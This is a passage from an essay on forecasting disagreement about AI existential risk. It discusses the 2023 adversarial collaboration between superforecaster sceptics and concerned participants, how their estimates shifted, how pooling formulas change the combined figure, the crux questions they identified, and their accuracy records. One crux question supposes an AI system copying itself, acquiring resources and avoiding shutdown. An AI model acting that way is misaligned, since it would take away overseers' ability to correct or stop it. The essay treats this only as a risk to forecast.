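The Institute responded to complaints about the format by running a smaller, more intensive project in April and May 2023. *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, by Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, describes how the project brought together eleven sceptics, nine of them superforecasters, and eleven people concerned about AI. The question was whether, by 2100, AI would cause an existential catastrophe, meaning extinction or a collapse lasting at least a million years.

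The sceptics put in a median of 80 hours and the concerned group 31. Both groups read background material and argued on a forum. Every two weeks, participants also had a one-to-one video call with someone from the other side, in which each had to summarise the other's view.

| | Median before | Median after | Mean before | Mean after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sceptics | 0.10% | 0.12% | 0.54% | 0.46% |
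| Concerned | 25% | 20% | 28.4% | 23.8% |

Nearly all of the narrowing came from the concerned group, where six people lowered their estimates and nobody raised theirs. Little of even this small change came from the debate. Three of the six said that governments and the public had begun to take AI more seriously after GPT-4 was released, just before the project started. Only one cited something that sounds like an argument, a better understanding of how often other species died out after humans appeared. The project had no comparison group that followed the news without debating, so it can't show that the debate had any effect.

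The combined probability also depends heavily on the pooling formula. Averaging the final medians of 20% and 0.12% gives about 10%, but logarithmic pooling gives 1.7%. A government that wanted one number from these 22 people would have to choose a formula, and nothing the participants said would help it choose.

Misunderstanding doesn't seem to explain the result. Rosenberg and colleagues judged that each group could summarise the other's arguments well, though a reader of the Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* noticed an exception. The sceptics' summary of the concerned group's arguments left out the point that group had put first, that survival requires many things to go right. In the interview *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks*, Karger, the Institute's research director, said there was no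 evidence that 1,000 hours of engagement would have produced agreement where 50 to 100 had not.

The participants also searched for cruxes, much as the Krantz project would have people do. They and the organisers came up with about 250 ideas for questions whose answers would be known by 2030. One of the best was whether METR, a group that tests AI systems, or a similar body would find that a system could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. Learning the answer would be expected to narrow the gap between a typical pair of opponents from 22.7 percentage points to 21.5.

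That figure is an average over both possible answers, so it understates how much one of them could change the sceptics' estimate. The sceptics, who were unmoved by theoretical arguments, gave such a finding only about a 1% chance but said that it would raise their estimate of catastrophe from 0.1% to 1%.

Another highly informative question for both groups was whether their own peers would change their minds by 2030. Rosenberg and colleagues think this is probably because people expect their peers to change their views only if important new evidence appears. If so, participants treated other people's opinions as evidence, as Aumann's theorem requires. But they gave very little weight to the other side's opinions.

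Much of the dispute was about timing. Both groups gave about a 90% chance that AI would outperform people at nearly all economically relevant thinking by 2100. For a broader set of disasters over the next thousand years, including a halving of the population and widespread misery, the concerned group gave a 40% chance and the sceptics 30%. But the concerned group expected AI to displace humans as the main force shaping the future by 2045, and the sceptics by 2450. The sceptics assumed that the world usually changes slowly, while the concerned group started from what happened to large mammals when a more intelligent species arrived. Aumann's theorem assumes that people share the same priors, and these groups did not.

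Scientists who work with their rivals on joint experiments report somewhat more change in their beliefs. In *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries*, about 34% said that they or their opponent had changed their beliefs, 24% said that nobody had, and 41% said it was complicated. Some in the last group had learned when their own theory held and when their rival's did. Unlike people forecasting events in 2100, these scientists could run a study and look at the result.

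### Agreement, accuracy and action

If the two sides won't converge, an outsider might hope to learn which has the better judgment. By September 2025, events had settled 38 of the tournament's 172 questions. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports that both groups had underestimated AI progress, the superforecasters by more than the experts. On four measures of that progress, the superforecasters had given an average probability of 9.7% to what happened, compared with 24.6% for the experts. Superforecasters had also given AI a 2.3% chance of reaching gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, the year it did so.

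Across all the topics, though, the groups were about equally accurate, and people's accuracy barely correlated with their views on long-term risk, so their track records don't yet show whose estimate for 2100 to trust.

Although the participants hadn't agreed, the median of their forecasts was about one standard deviation more accurate than individual forecasts. A group that only wants a good estimate may do better to combine its members' forecasts than to keep talking until they agree.

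A group may also be able to act together without matching probabilities. Several of the sceptics in the 2023 project objected to that label, and one said, "I think for us a 1% risk is a high risk." Another thought that a 1% chance of most of humanity dying called for the same policies as a 25% chance, because both were far too high. This sceptic and a member of the concerned group could support the same safety law even if their estimates differed by a factor of 25. Unlike the neighbours with their one-way street, they would want it for the same reason.
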